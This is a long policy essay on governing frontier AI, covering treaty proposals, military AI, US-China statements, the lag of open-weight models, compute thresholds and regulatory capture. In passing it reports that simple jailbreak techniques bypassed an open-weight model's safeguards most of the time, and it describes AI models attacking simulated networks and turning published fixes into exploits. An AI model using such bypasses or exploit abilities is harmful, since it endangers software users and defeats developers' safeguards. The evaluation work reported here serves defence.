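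Within 120 days, every country would have to place any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. It would also have to update its register of clusters every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips. The limit is set at 16 so that no one could quickly break the training cap with an undeclared cluster. At full speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

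This protection would weaken if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it would fall 81-fold in four years, and a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about 1.2 × 10^22, which the same 16 chips could perform in nine days. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into better general-purpose methods. Governments would enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and spying, which MIRI's team thinks feasible because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This is probably the weakest part of the plan, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips, and the number of skilled people matters less as AI agents take over more of the research.

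Secret government projects would also be difficult to rule out. MIRI's team thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. But a hidden centre with 9,000, running at 40% of full speed, would pass 10^24 FLOP in just over three days and reach 10^26 in about eleven months. Police could search for smaller sites, unless their own government was hiding them. In that case, the draft relies on intelligence and on inspections that one country can demand of another.

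Countries outside MIRI's proposed agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If they pursued superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. Taiwan needs special treatment because it makes most of the chips but China does not recognize it as a state. Taiwan already allows nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, without belonging to the NPT, and could accept a similar arrangement for AI. MIRI admits that its plan would give up the American lead in AI and that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to accept it.

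*Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty* (Carayannis and Draper, 2022) proposes a treaty in which all states would commit to ending existing wars and preventing new ones, together with a convention on cyberweapons and AI. Carayannis and Draper fear that a state might use a superintelligence to conquer others, or that a superintelligence might wage war for its own ends. They reason that states often join treaties they dislike because standing apart from a shared norm puts them at a disadvantage, and they hope a superintelligence might conform for similar reasons. However, the UN Charter has prohibited aggressive war since 1945, and countries still fight. A peace treaty might make governments less desperate to win an AI race, but they would still need a way to find out whether a rival was training a forbidden model.

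| Plan | Who must join | What inspectors or members check | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | The US and allied chip-producing countries, with China probably outside | National rules, chip registers and large data centres | They cannot import large quantities of advanced chips |
| Miotti | Any state that wishes to | Large stocks of chips, which members report themselves at first | No penalty |
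| Scher and colleagues | The US and China first, then all states | Chip clusters, training runs and research | No AI chips, then sanctions and possible disruption |
| Carayannis and Draper | All states | Mainly whether states keep the peace | Pressure from a shared norm |

### Military AI

Laws on civilian AI mostly exempt armed forces. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes the lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence. A developer that sells one model to both the public and an army still has duties for the civilian version, so these exemptions matter most for systems that only an army uses.

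The governments that would write an AI treaty also build military AI and buy it from the companies they would regulate. These roles can conflict, as they did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. China has a long-standing policy of directing civilian technology to its armed forces.

The NPT is a poor model because IAEA inspectors do not monitor the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear states. If an AI treaty exempted the American and Chinese armed forces in the same way, a developer could avoid the limits by moving its largest training run to a military data centre. The proposals from Miotti and MIRI's team both cover military systems for this reason. But each military would be reluctant to let the other's inspectors into buildings where it ran classified models. Monitoring that measured the amount of computing without revealing its content would make inspection somewhat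 easier to accept.

A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is even harder to verify than a cap on computing. A satellite can photograph a missile launch but can't show whether an officer or a program chose the target. Each side could also change its software the day after an inspection. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target is technically involved in the decision, but may do little more than accept the program's choice.

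### What Washington and Beijing have said

The two governments' clearest statement on limiting AI came after President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024. Both published accounts of the meeting that affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement includes no inspections, but it may not need any, because each government has its own strong reason not to let software start a nuclear war. For the same reason, the promise probably changed little.

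President Trump and Xi discussed AI at least twice in the autumn of 2026.

| Meeting | Commitment or claim | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts from both governments |
| Washington, September 2026 | An AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents | Written list of outcomes |
| Washington, September 2026 | The armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication | The same document |
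| Shenzhen, November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Xi's own words, in China's account |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that use AI | An interview with the US Treasury secretary |

Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the September commitments in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). They are modest but useful. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Washington could use the incident channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, five years before they signed the NPT. MIRI's team also wants a treaty process to begin with confidence-building steps.

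Even the American and Chinese written accounts differ. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's list does not include this agreement and refers to AI throughout.

The evidence for the military pledge is weaker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. In remarks reproduced in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first spoke of humans taking part in "any military decisions", then said that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Under the second, narrower promise, a drone could choose and attack a single vehicle without a human's approval, as long as nobody counted the attack as major.

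China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only Xi's call for the two countries to work together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. It does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work.

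Neither leader has proposed anything like a cap on training. At Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. China's government has been more willing to call for cooperation, but it gives up less by doing so, since a mutual limit would stop the United States from pulling further ahead.

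### The Paris Call

Other governments have not waited for the United States and China to act. On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. They backed independent public assessments of advanced models, faster warnings about serious incidents and accountability for developers, Macron said in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026).

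*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, signed the resulting declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it.

The companies' signatures let other governments deal directly with two of the five largest American frontier developers, even though the US government stayed away. But the signatories promised outside testing only "where appropriate", and set no deadlines or common limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. A company that ignores it risks only some embarrassment.

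Britain wants to bring international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). The United States and China are both members, so they would at least have to respond.

### The countries left out

Many countries would object that nobody chose the United States and China to govern AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has faced this complaint throughout its history. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid" in 1998, shortly after India's second round of tests. The treaty let five states keep their weapons because they had tested them early enough, which India had not. An AI agreement that let only today's leaders train large models would have the same flaw.

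MIRI's plan is easier to defend than one that copies the NPT, because its cap also binds the leaders. But the two countries would still run the system. If a university in Brazil wanted to train a Portuguese language model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, inspectors from either Washington or Beijing could refuse permission. Brazil would have no equivalent power over a project in California. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can respond to danger more quickly. They add that other states could attend some of its discussions, and that council members would pay the regular budget.

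The other main worry is that some countries would lose access to the technology. Belfield expects the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which buy many advanced chips but lack strong frontier regulation, to resent losing them. They could at least afford to set up a regulator and apply for certification. A poorer country might have no engineers to staff one, and would then lose access because it was poor, not because it had done anything dangerous.

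Belfield answers that his agency would have to share AI's benefits as well as police its risks. He points to proposals from France's national AI commission for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing in developing countries. He also argues that American export controls already restrict who can buy chips, so under an agreement countries would at least know what they have to do to get them. MIRI's plan would let members keep using existing models and would make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

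Excluded states have reason to doubt such promises. The NPT's members without nuclear weapons have mostly kept their side of the bargain, and are still waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm. Excluded states would be better protected if the benefits came first, for example if the leading states had to build data centres in poorer countries before those countries accepted inspections. A fixed end date would also help, because members who had been treated badly could then refuse to renew the agreement.

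The strongest reply is that an AI catastrophe would cross borders. If superintelligence threatens everyone, a country with no AI industry benefits from a halt and gives up very little. This argument will persuade only governments that take the danger seriously. A government that sees AI mainly as a route out of poverty would be giving up growth to prevent something it doesn't expect.

Middle powers are in a better position to bargain. The Netherlands could demand a seat on the council in exchange for keeping ASML's machines from outsiders, and Japan and South Korea have similar leverage. MIRI's draft suggests that states with particular influence over AI development might join. Countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh have no comparable leverage, so their influence would depend on acting together, most likely through the United Nations.

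## What escapes when only the leaders are regulated?

No treaty yet binds the developers who trail the leaders, and most laws on frontier AI don't cover them. If a regulator makes OpenAI or Google withhold a dangerous ability, the protection lasts only until another developer offers the same ability. Irreplaceability, the premise that others can't quickly take a leader's place, depends on how long other developers need to match the leader.

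### How far behind are the followers?

Researchers usually measure the lag by counting the months between the best closed model first reaching a score and the best open-weight model reaching a similar one. Epoch AI does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have been an average of 8 ECI points behind the best closed models, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

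*How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests and finds a longer lag for open-weight models on the tests whose questions are private. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, so public tests probably understate the lag.

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, and OpenAI and Google have released open ones. In testimony to Congress, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, cited a separate Epoch AI estimate of how far Chinese models lag. The estimate is an average since 2023, so it is a poor guide to the lag today.

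The most detailed measurements concern hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner level to work for an expert with ten years' experience. They also attacked simulated company networks, including one that takes 32 steps to break into completely, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

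On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the networks, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI did not tune its setup for the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. But the networks had no active defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run bank.

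Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes later tests of a newer Chinese model on harder networks.

| Followers | What the tests cover | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
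| Open-weight models | Public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | Undated | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models | Private tests (*How far behind are open models*) | Undated | 8–10 months |
| Chinese models | General ability, average since 2023 (Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood) | January 2026 | 7 months |
| Open-weight models | Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models | Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
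| Open-weight models | Hacking, harder networks (AISI) | December 2026 | About 5 months |

It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. For hacking, it has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of around three months for general ability, and that gap has widened slightly since then.

A wide gap in scores can also close quickly. In the British and American testing institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026), Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. On three of AISI's new networks,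 K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5, one of the two models the US government had restricted in June. Anthropic had a better model by then, and neither Mythos 5 nor K3.1 Pro completed AISI's hardest network. Still, anyone could now download a model with roughly the hacking ability that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had tried to keep from foreigners five months earlier.

These lags are measured from one public release to another. A developer has a new model for some time before releasing it, so a regulator with early access gets a longer warning than the table shows.

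### Models that anyone can copy

Open-weight release is the simplest way for an ability to escape. Zhipu, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. In August 2026 Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which can turn a software flaw into a complete attack on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's protected models. Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, published the paper, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly hindered its tests of earlier open-weight models.

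A developer can't recall a model after publishing its weights, but it can remove dangerous abilities beforehand. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This precaution is useful, and no American regulator compelled it, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests.

Followers can also copy some of a leader's abilities through distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China write in a joint report that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. The committees' chairmen warned in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* that the resulting copies may lack the original's safeguards. A law could therefore make an American developer's model safer without making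 the copy safer.

Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a developer can slow it by keeping that model private. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. Fasano and colleagues report that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, was similarly good at building attacks. Zhipu may have learned from other American models that were on general sale, or worked out the methods itself, but in either case withholding one model did not preserve the lead for long.

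Stealing a model's weights would reduce the lag to almost nothing, and the stolen models could include ones the developer had not released. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each took one byte, the model would be 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive and takes about six hours to send over a fast office connection. The thief would still need a lot of chips to run it for many users. Rules on the leaders can make theft harder, but they do nothing about a rival that trains an equally good model honestly.

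### When the same ability needs less computing

Better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need this much after t years:

10^26 / r^t

Suppose the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today, which is California's threshold, could then be matched with 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, after log 10 / log r years. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of r = 3 for their treaty, which gives 1 / 0.477, or about 2.1 years. After 4.2 years, 10^24 FLOP would be enough.

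The tenfold fall takes 3.3 years if r is 2, but only 1.4 years if r is 5. If AI is making research faster, r may have risen since Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025.

Followers can reduce the compute they need faster than the general trend. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, which was released in August 2025 and scores 150 on the ECI. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, scores 148 and took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh as much. A threefold annual improvement would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Distillation might explain some of the difference, as might tests that overstate the capabilities of open-weight models. Epoch AI also labels its GPT-5 figure speculative, and one comparison is not enough to establish a yearly rate.

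Compute thresholds can miss models that perform nearly as well as the leaders. Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 score within six points of GPT-5, but their estimated training compute is below 10^25 FLOP, so EU law does not presume that they pose systemic risk. The European Commission could still designate them individually.

AI capabilities that first require a data centre eventually stop needing one. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. A regulator that relies on inspecting large clusters of chips could not find the people running these smaller models.

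### Caputo's argument

Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly all regulation of frontier AI depends on the assumption that developers make models more capable mainly by pre-training them with more compute and data. Regulation was fairly easy while this was true. Large training runs needed scarce chips, so few companies could afford them and governments could see who they were. Scaling laws also gave regulators a rough idea of what the next model could do.

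When Caputo wrote in January 2025, several leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pre-training runs, possibly because of a shortage of text. He cites an estimate that the world's total stock of text is around 300 trillion tokens, only about twenty times what leading models were already using. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest level that developers can reach by scaling up pre-training alone.

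Suppose the leaders get stuck. They need fewer of the best chips, so chips become cheaper and newcomers can afford to catch up. Researchers leave the large companies to try their own ideas. Investors can no longer predict which company will make the next breakthrough, so they spread their money over many small ones. The regulator then has to watch dozens of developers, with less idea of what each will produce. Export controls on chips also become much less effective, because a shortage of chips no longer holds developers back. Caputo thinks China's regulators may cope best, since they already keep a register of many different algorithms.

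Caputo also describes how the large companies could keep their advantage. Reasoning models use more computing power to answer a question, developers use computing power to generate artificial training data, and AI may automate some of the research. All three favor companies with many chips. So far, this is closer to what has happened. The five largest owners of AI chips have increased their share, and OpenAI and Anthropic have pulled ahead of most other developers. The crowded frontier Caputo warned about has not appeared, though his warning about thresholds has held up well.

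Computing at the time of use is a particular problem for rules that count only training. At list prices, one long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could therefore run the cheaper model 71 times for the price of one run of the other. If each run had an independent 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded would be:

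1 − 0.98^71 ≈ 76%

Repeated attempts don't help with a step the model can't do at all, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on these networks. But a user with a large budget can sometimes get more from a model than its training compute would suggest.

Caputo considers making cloud companies report customers who use far more computing to run a model than its developer used to train it. He admits this would be intrusive and would fail if dangerous use didn't require unusual amounts of computing. It would also miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines. Controlling the spread of ideas would be even harder. DeepSeek reproduced the main advance of OpenAI's o1 in its R1 model within a few months, although OpenAI had revealed little about how o1 worked. Caputo would prefer governments to watch for new sources of progress, not only for new models from known companies. Governments could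 also offer small developers free safety tests, with an accreditation that might attract customers or lower their insurance costs.

### Moving away and splitting up

A developer might also leave the jurisdiction. This is less effective when the law applies to anyone who sells there, because a company that moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Dubai would still want American and European customers. It would also need an export licence to take advanced chips to some countries. Relocation works better for a company that keeps its best model for internal research and sells nothing made with it, because a regulator could not reach it through its customers.

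A developer can avoid a threshold that applies to each model by splitting a project into several smaller models. Suppose a developer wants to use 3 × 10^26 FLOP, three times California's threshold. It could train four models with 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP each, one for biology, one for programming and so on, and write a program that sends each question to the right one. None of the models would exceed the threshold. The developer would waste some computing, because every model would have to learn language separately, and the product might be worse at questions that cut across fields. A law based on a company's total spending, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would make splitting pointless.

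### Are American companies fleeing regulation?

The House committees began their investigation in April 2026 and published the results on 20 November. They examined three American companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely Americans use these models.

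The committees attribute the trend to price, easy customisation and performance close to the frontier. Their chairmen, both Republicans, accuse China of using cheap models to make other countries dependent on it. They compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, since Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. DoorDash estimated that it could take six months to replace one Chinese model it had built into a larger system.

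Price is a much better explanation than regulation. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 on hacking tasks that both models solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, against $15.17 for Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic spent $45 million a year on complying with a safety law, that would be 0.1% of the $45 billion in annualised revenue it was reportedly approaching in May. Passing on the whole cost would add ten cents to a $100 bill. The $45 million is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the true figure were ten times higher.

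Stricter regulation might change this. When a company runs an open-weight model itself, no supplier can alter or withdraw it, which AISI lists among the benefits of such models. The sudden withdrawal of Fable 5 in June made that benefit more valuable. Filters that block harmless requests could also drive customers away. But the committees had begun investigating Airbnb and Anysphere two months before Fable 5 was withdrawn, so the withdrawal can't have started the trend.

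Even if regulation isn't causing companies to switch to Chinese open-weight models, each switch reduces the reach of regulation, because no developer can monitor or cut off a copy that runs on Airbnb's own servers. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight alternatives. A ban would regulate the users, which is a much larger job than regulating a few developers. American open-weight models could win back customers, but people could remove their safeguards too.

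### What a few months can buy

The best reply to all this is that new dangers often appear at the leading developers first. A regulator that controls those developers for a few months can find out what is coming and help others prepare. The clearest example is Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview. By Anthropic's count, its partners used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had an open-weight model of similar ability. Some of those flaws might never have mattered, but the ones that engineers repaired stay fixed even after other developers catch up.

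Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw and another to repair it, and users take three more to install the update. A four-month lead over attackers would then leave some users exposed for a month. Publishing a repair can even help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes tests in which GLM-5.3 used published repairs to attack versions of the Firefox browser that had not yet received them. With faster updates, the same lead would protect more users.

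The committees' report also describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. It cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The chairmen conclude that people can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. That seems too strong as a general claim, given Barry's estimate of six to seven months, though the gap seems shorter for some kinds of attack.

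A delay of months is less useful against biological weapons. Governments might have time to warn laboratories and tighten checks on DNA orders, but probably not to develop a vaccine and produce enough of it for everyone. Once open-weight models caught up, any that could help make such a weapon would remain available. AISI's lag estimates cover only hacking, so the lag in biology could be shorter or longer. A delay does almost nothing to prevent fraud and fake images, because models well behind the frontier are already good enough for both.

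If the danger is that developers will lose control of their models, a few months' lead could be valuable if the leader used it to find out what goes wrong and published the results. Followers could then avoid the same mistakes. But a careless follower could ignore the results, and Scher and colleagues would consider even one such follower too many.

Regulation can also shrink the lead it depends on. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead and a law slows their research by a quarter for a year, so they make nine months' progress in twelve. If the followers keep their pace, the lead shrinks to one month. If half of the followers' progress depends on copying the leaders, they slow down by an eighth and the lead shrinks to two and a half months. If all of it does, the lead stays at four months. The House committees believe that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities taken from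 American models. If they are right, slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too, and the United States would lose less of its lead than opponents of regulation fear.

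## Does targeting the dominant firms entrench them?

A law that slows the leading developers helps their followers catch up, but regulation can also protect the companies it targets. A small agency that can closely supervise five developers could hardly supervise fifty, so it may come to prefer having only five. It might write rules that newcomers can't afford to follow, let the leaders advise it on those rules, and oppose any attempt to break the leaders up. Eventually the government might depend on these companies too much to punish them. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

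### Who can afford to comply?

Many costs of obeying a safety law are fixed. A developer has to hire lawyers, write a safety framework and protect its weights whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Suppose this costs $20 million a year. A firm with $50 million in revenue would spend 40% of it on compliance, while a firm with $50 billion would spend 0.04%. The smaller firm would probably close or sell itself to the larger one.

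*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an earlier paper by Vipra and Korinek, applies this argument to the 2023 calls for regulation by the heads of Google and OpenAI. Whatever the executives' motives, established companies would find new rules easier to follow than newcomers would. The paper doesn't measure the effect in AI, and the best evidence comes from the GDPR, Europe's privacy law. The economists Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of this change had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising.

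A high threshold removes large firms' advantage over small ones, as the table shows for the same $20 million cost and California's $500 million revenue threshold.

| Annual revenue | Share spent if every developer must comply | Share spent if only developers above $500 million must comply |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |
| $499 million | 4% | 0% |
| $501 million | 4% | 4% |
| $50 billion | 0.04% | 0.04% |

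The threshold spares small firms but creates a problem for those just below it. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million in sales gains $2 million in revenue but has to pay a $20 million bill. If it keeps 10% of extra sales as profit, it has to grow past $700 million to be better off than it was just below the threshold, because 10% of the extra $200 million is $20 million. Some firms would rather stop growing. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, an unusually large number of companies have 49.

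The threshold is unlikely to hold back a serious rival to the leading AI developers. Anthropic's annualised revenue more than tripled in the first three months of 2026, and at that rate a company would grow from $500 million to $700 million in less than a month. The threshold is more likely to discourage a steady business that has trained one large model and does not aim to lead the field.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that an outdated threshold may cover small firms that can't comply. A law that initially burdened the leading firms would then make it harder for new firms to enter the market.

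### How companies come to shape their own regulation

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it serves them. A government can do things for companies that they can't do for themselves, such as keeping newcomers out of a market, and companies can offer politicians votes and campaign money in return. One of Stigler's examples was the American airline industry, whose regulator had not allowed any new major airline to start since 1938.

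Small groups tend to win these contests because each member has more at stake. Suppose a licensing rule earns five developers an extra $200 million each and costs 300 million customers $10 each. The customers lose three times as much as the developers gain, but nobody will spend a week fighting over $10, while each developer could spend $20 million on lobbyists and still gain $180 million. Targeted regulation fits this theory uncomfortably well, since it gives a few rich companies a strong common interest in the content of one law.

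Companies can capture a regulator without bribery or bad faith. Ball points out that officials in a complex technical field find it hard not to defer to the companies' expertise. An agency with twenty engineers that has to decide how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons will probably ask the people who already run such tests. Officials also get to know the companies' staff, and may hope to join them later at a much higher salary. Myers West, in *Concentrated Industry Power Is Shaping AI*, writes that a few firms have influenced AI research for more than a decade, including what counts as the leading edge. If she is right, a regulator that asks academics for independent advice may hear some of the firms' assumptions from them too.

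Groups outside the AI industry might also capture a regulator. Ball expects lawyers, doctors, educators and media companies to press a central AI agency to protect their own work, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review what an AI system produces. Lobbying would be easier for these groups if one agency had power over all the leading developers.

The developers are spending more to influence Washington. Lobbyists there received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, with Microsoft, Meta and Google spending the most, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according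 to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are small for such companies, and they show little about what the companies wanted. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's main lobbying subjects in the second quarter. A company could lobby for or against stricter rules on any of them.

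ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that each of the three leading developers has also published a blueprint for federal legislation. ARI, which wants stronger rules, objects that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't design it. It adds that all three have retreated from or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years. The blueprints don't prove capture, because Congress can ignore them and developers know things that legislators need to learn. But the EU's code of practice already closely matches frameworks that developers had written for themselves, so officials do sometimes adopt what the companies offer.

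### Money on both sides

Leading AI developers funded both sides of the regulation debate in the 2026 elections, which suggests that not all of them see regulation mainly as a shield against newcomers. Most of the money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts AI super PAC spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats.

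Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million. Such spending can frighten other legislators, and Stan says one of its purposes is to punish the sponsors of state AI rules.

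The money achieved less than either network hoped. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November's closest races, most Republicans either network backed also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

On the evidence so far, industry influence seems more likely to produce weak rules than rules that shut out newcomers. Ball observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for regulation that keeps rivals out. But companies can also capture a regulator by keeping its rules weak, and a mild national law that overrode stricter state laws would do that. Vipra and Korinek describe an earlier attempt to do this in Europe, where Google, Microsoft and others wanted duties to fall on businesses that build on general-purpose models rather than on the models'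 developers.

### Should governments break up the leaders or keep them few?

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for opening the industry. A few companies that control chips, cloud computing and models can overcharge their customers, favour their own applications and gain too much political influence. Antitrust lawsuits take years and deal with one company's conduct at a time, so the article prefers rules set in advance. A government could stop a company that owns one layer of the supply chain from competing in the next, or require it to serve rivals on equal terms. It could also offer public computing or encourage user-owned cooperatives. Open-weight models would help less than people expect, because anyone who runs them at scale still needs chips and data centres from the same few suppliers.

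Brookings shares many of these worries. It cites research finding that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, even though open ones were often cheaper and increasingly comparable in performance. Once a business has built its software around one model, switching to another is expensive and risky. Vipra and Korinek would break companies up only as a last resort, along the lines of the breakup of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly. For example, a company that invested in a frontier developer could not also invest in cloud computing or search engines.

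The case for leaving the field concentrated is that developers in a close race may cut back on safety work and release models too early. Vipra and Korinek take this seriously. They add that a monopolist's habit of selling less at a higher price could even be useful if each sale created risks for other people. Suppose every frontier developer has an independent 5% chance each year of releasing something disastrous. With five developers, the chance that at least one of them does so is:

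1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%

With ten, it is 40%. Supervising more firms would also cost more. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight most important banking groups. Similar teams for five AI developers would need at most 100 people, but for fifty they would need up to 1,000, and few people have the right skills.

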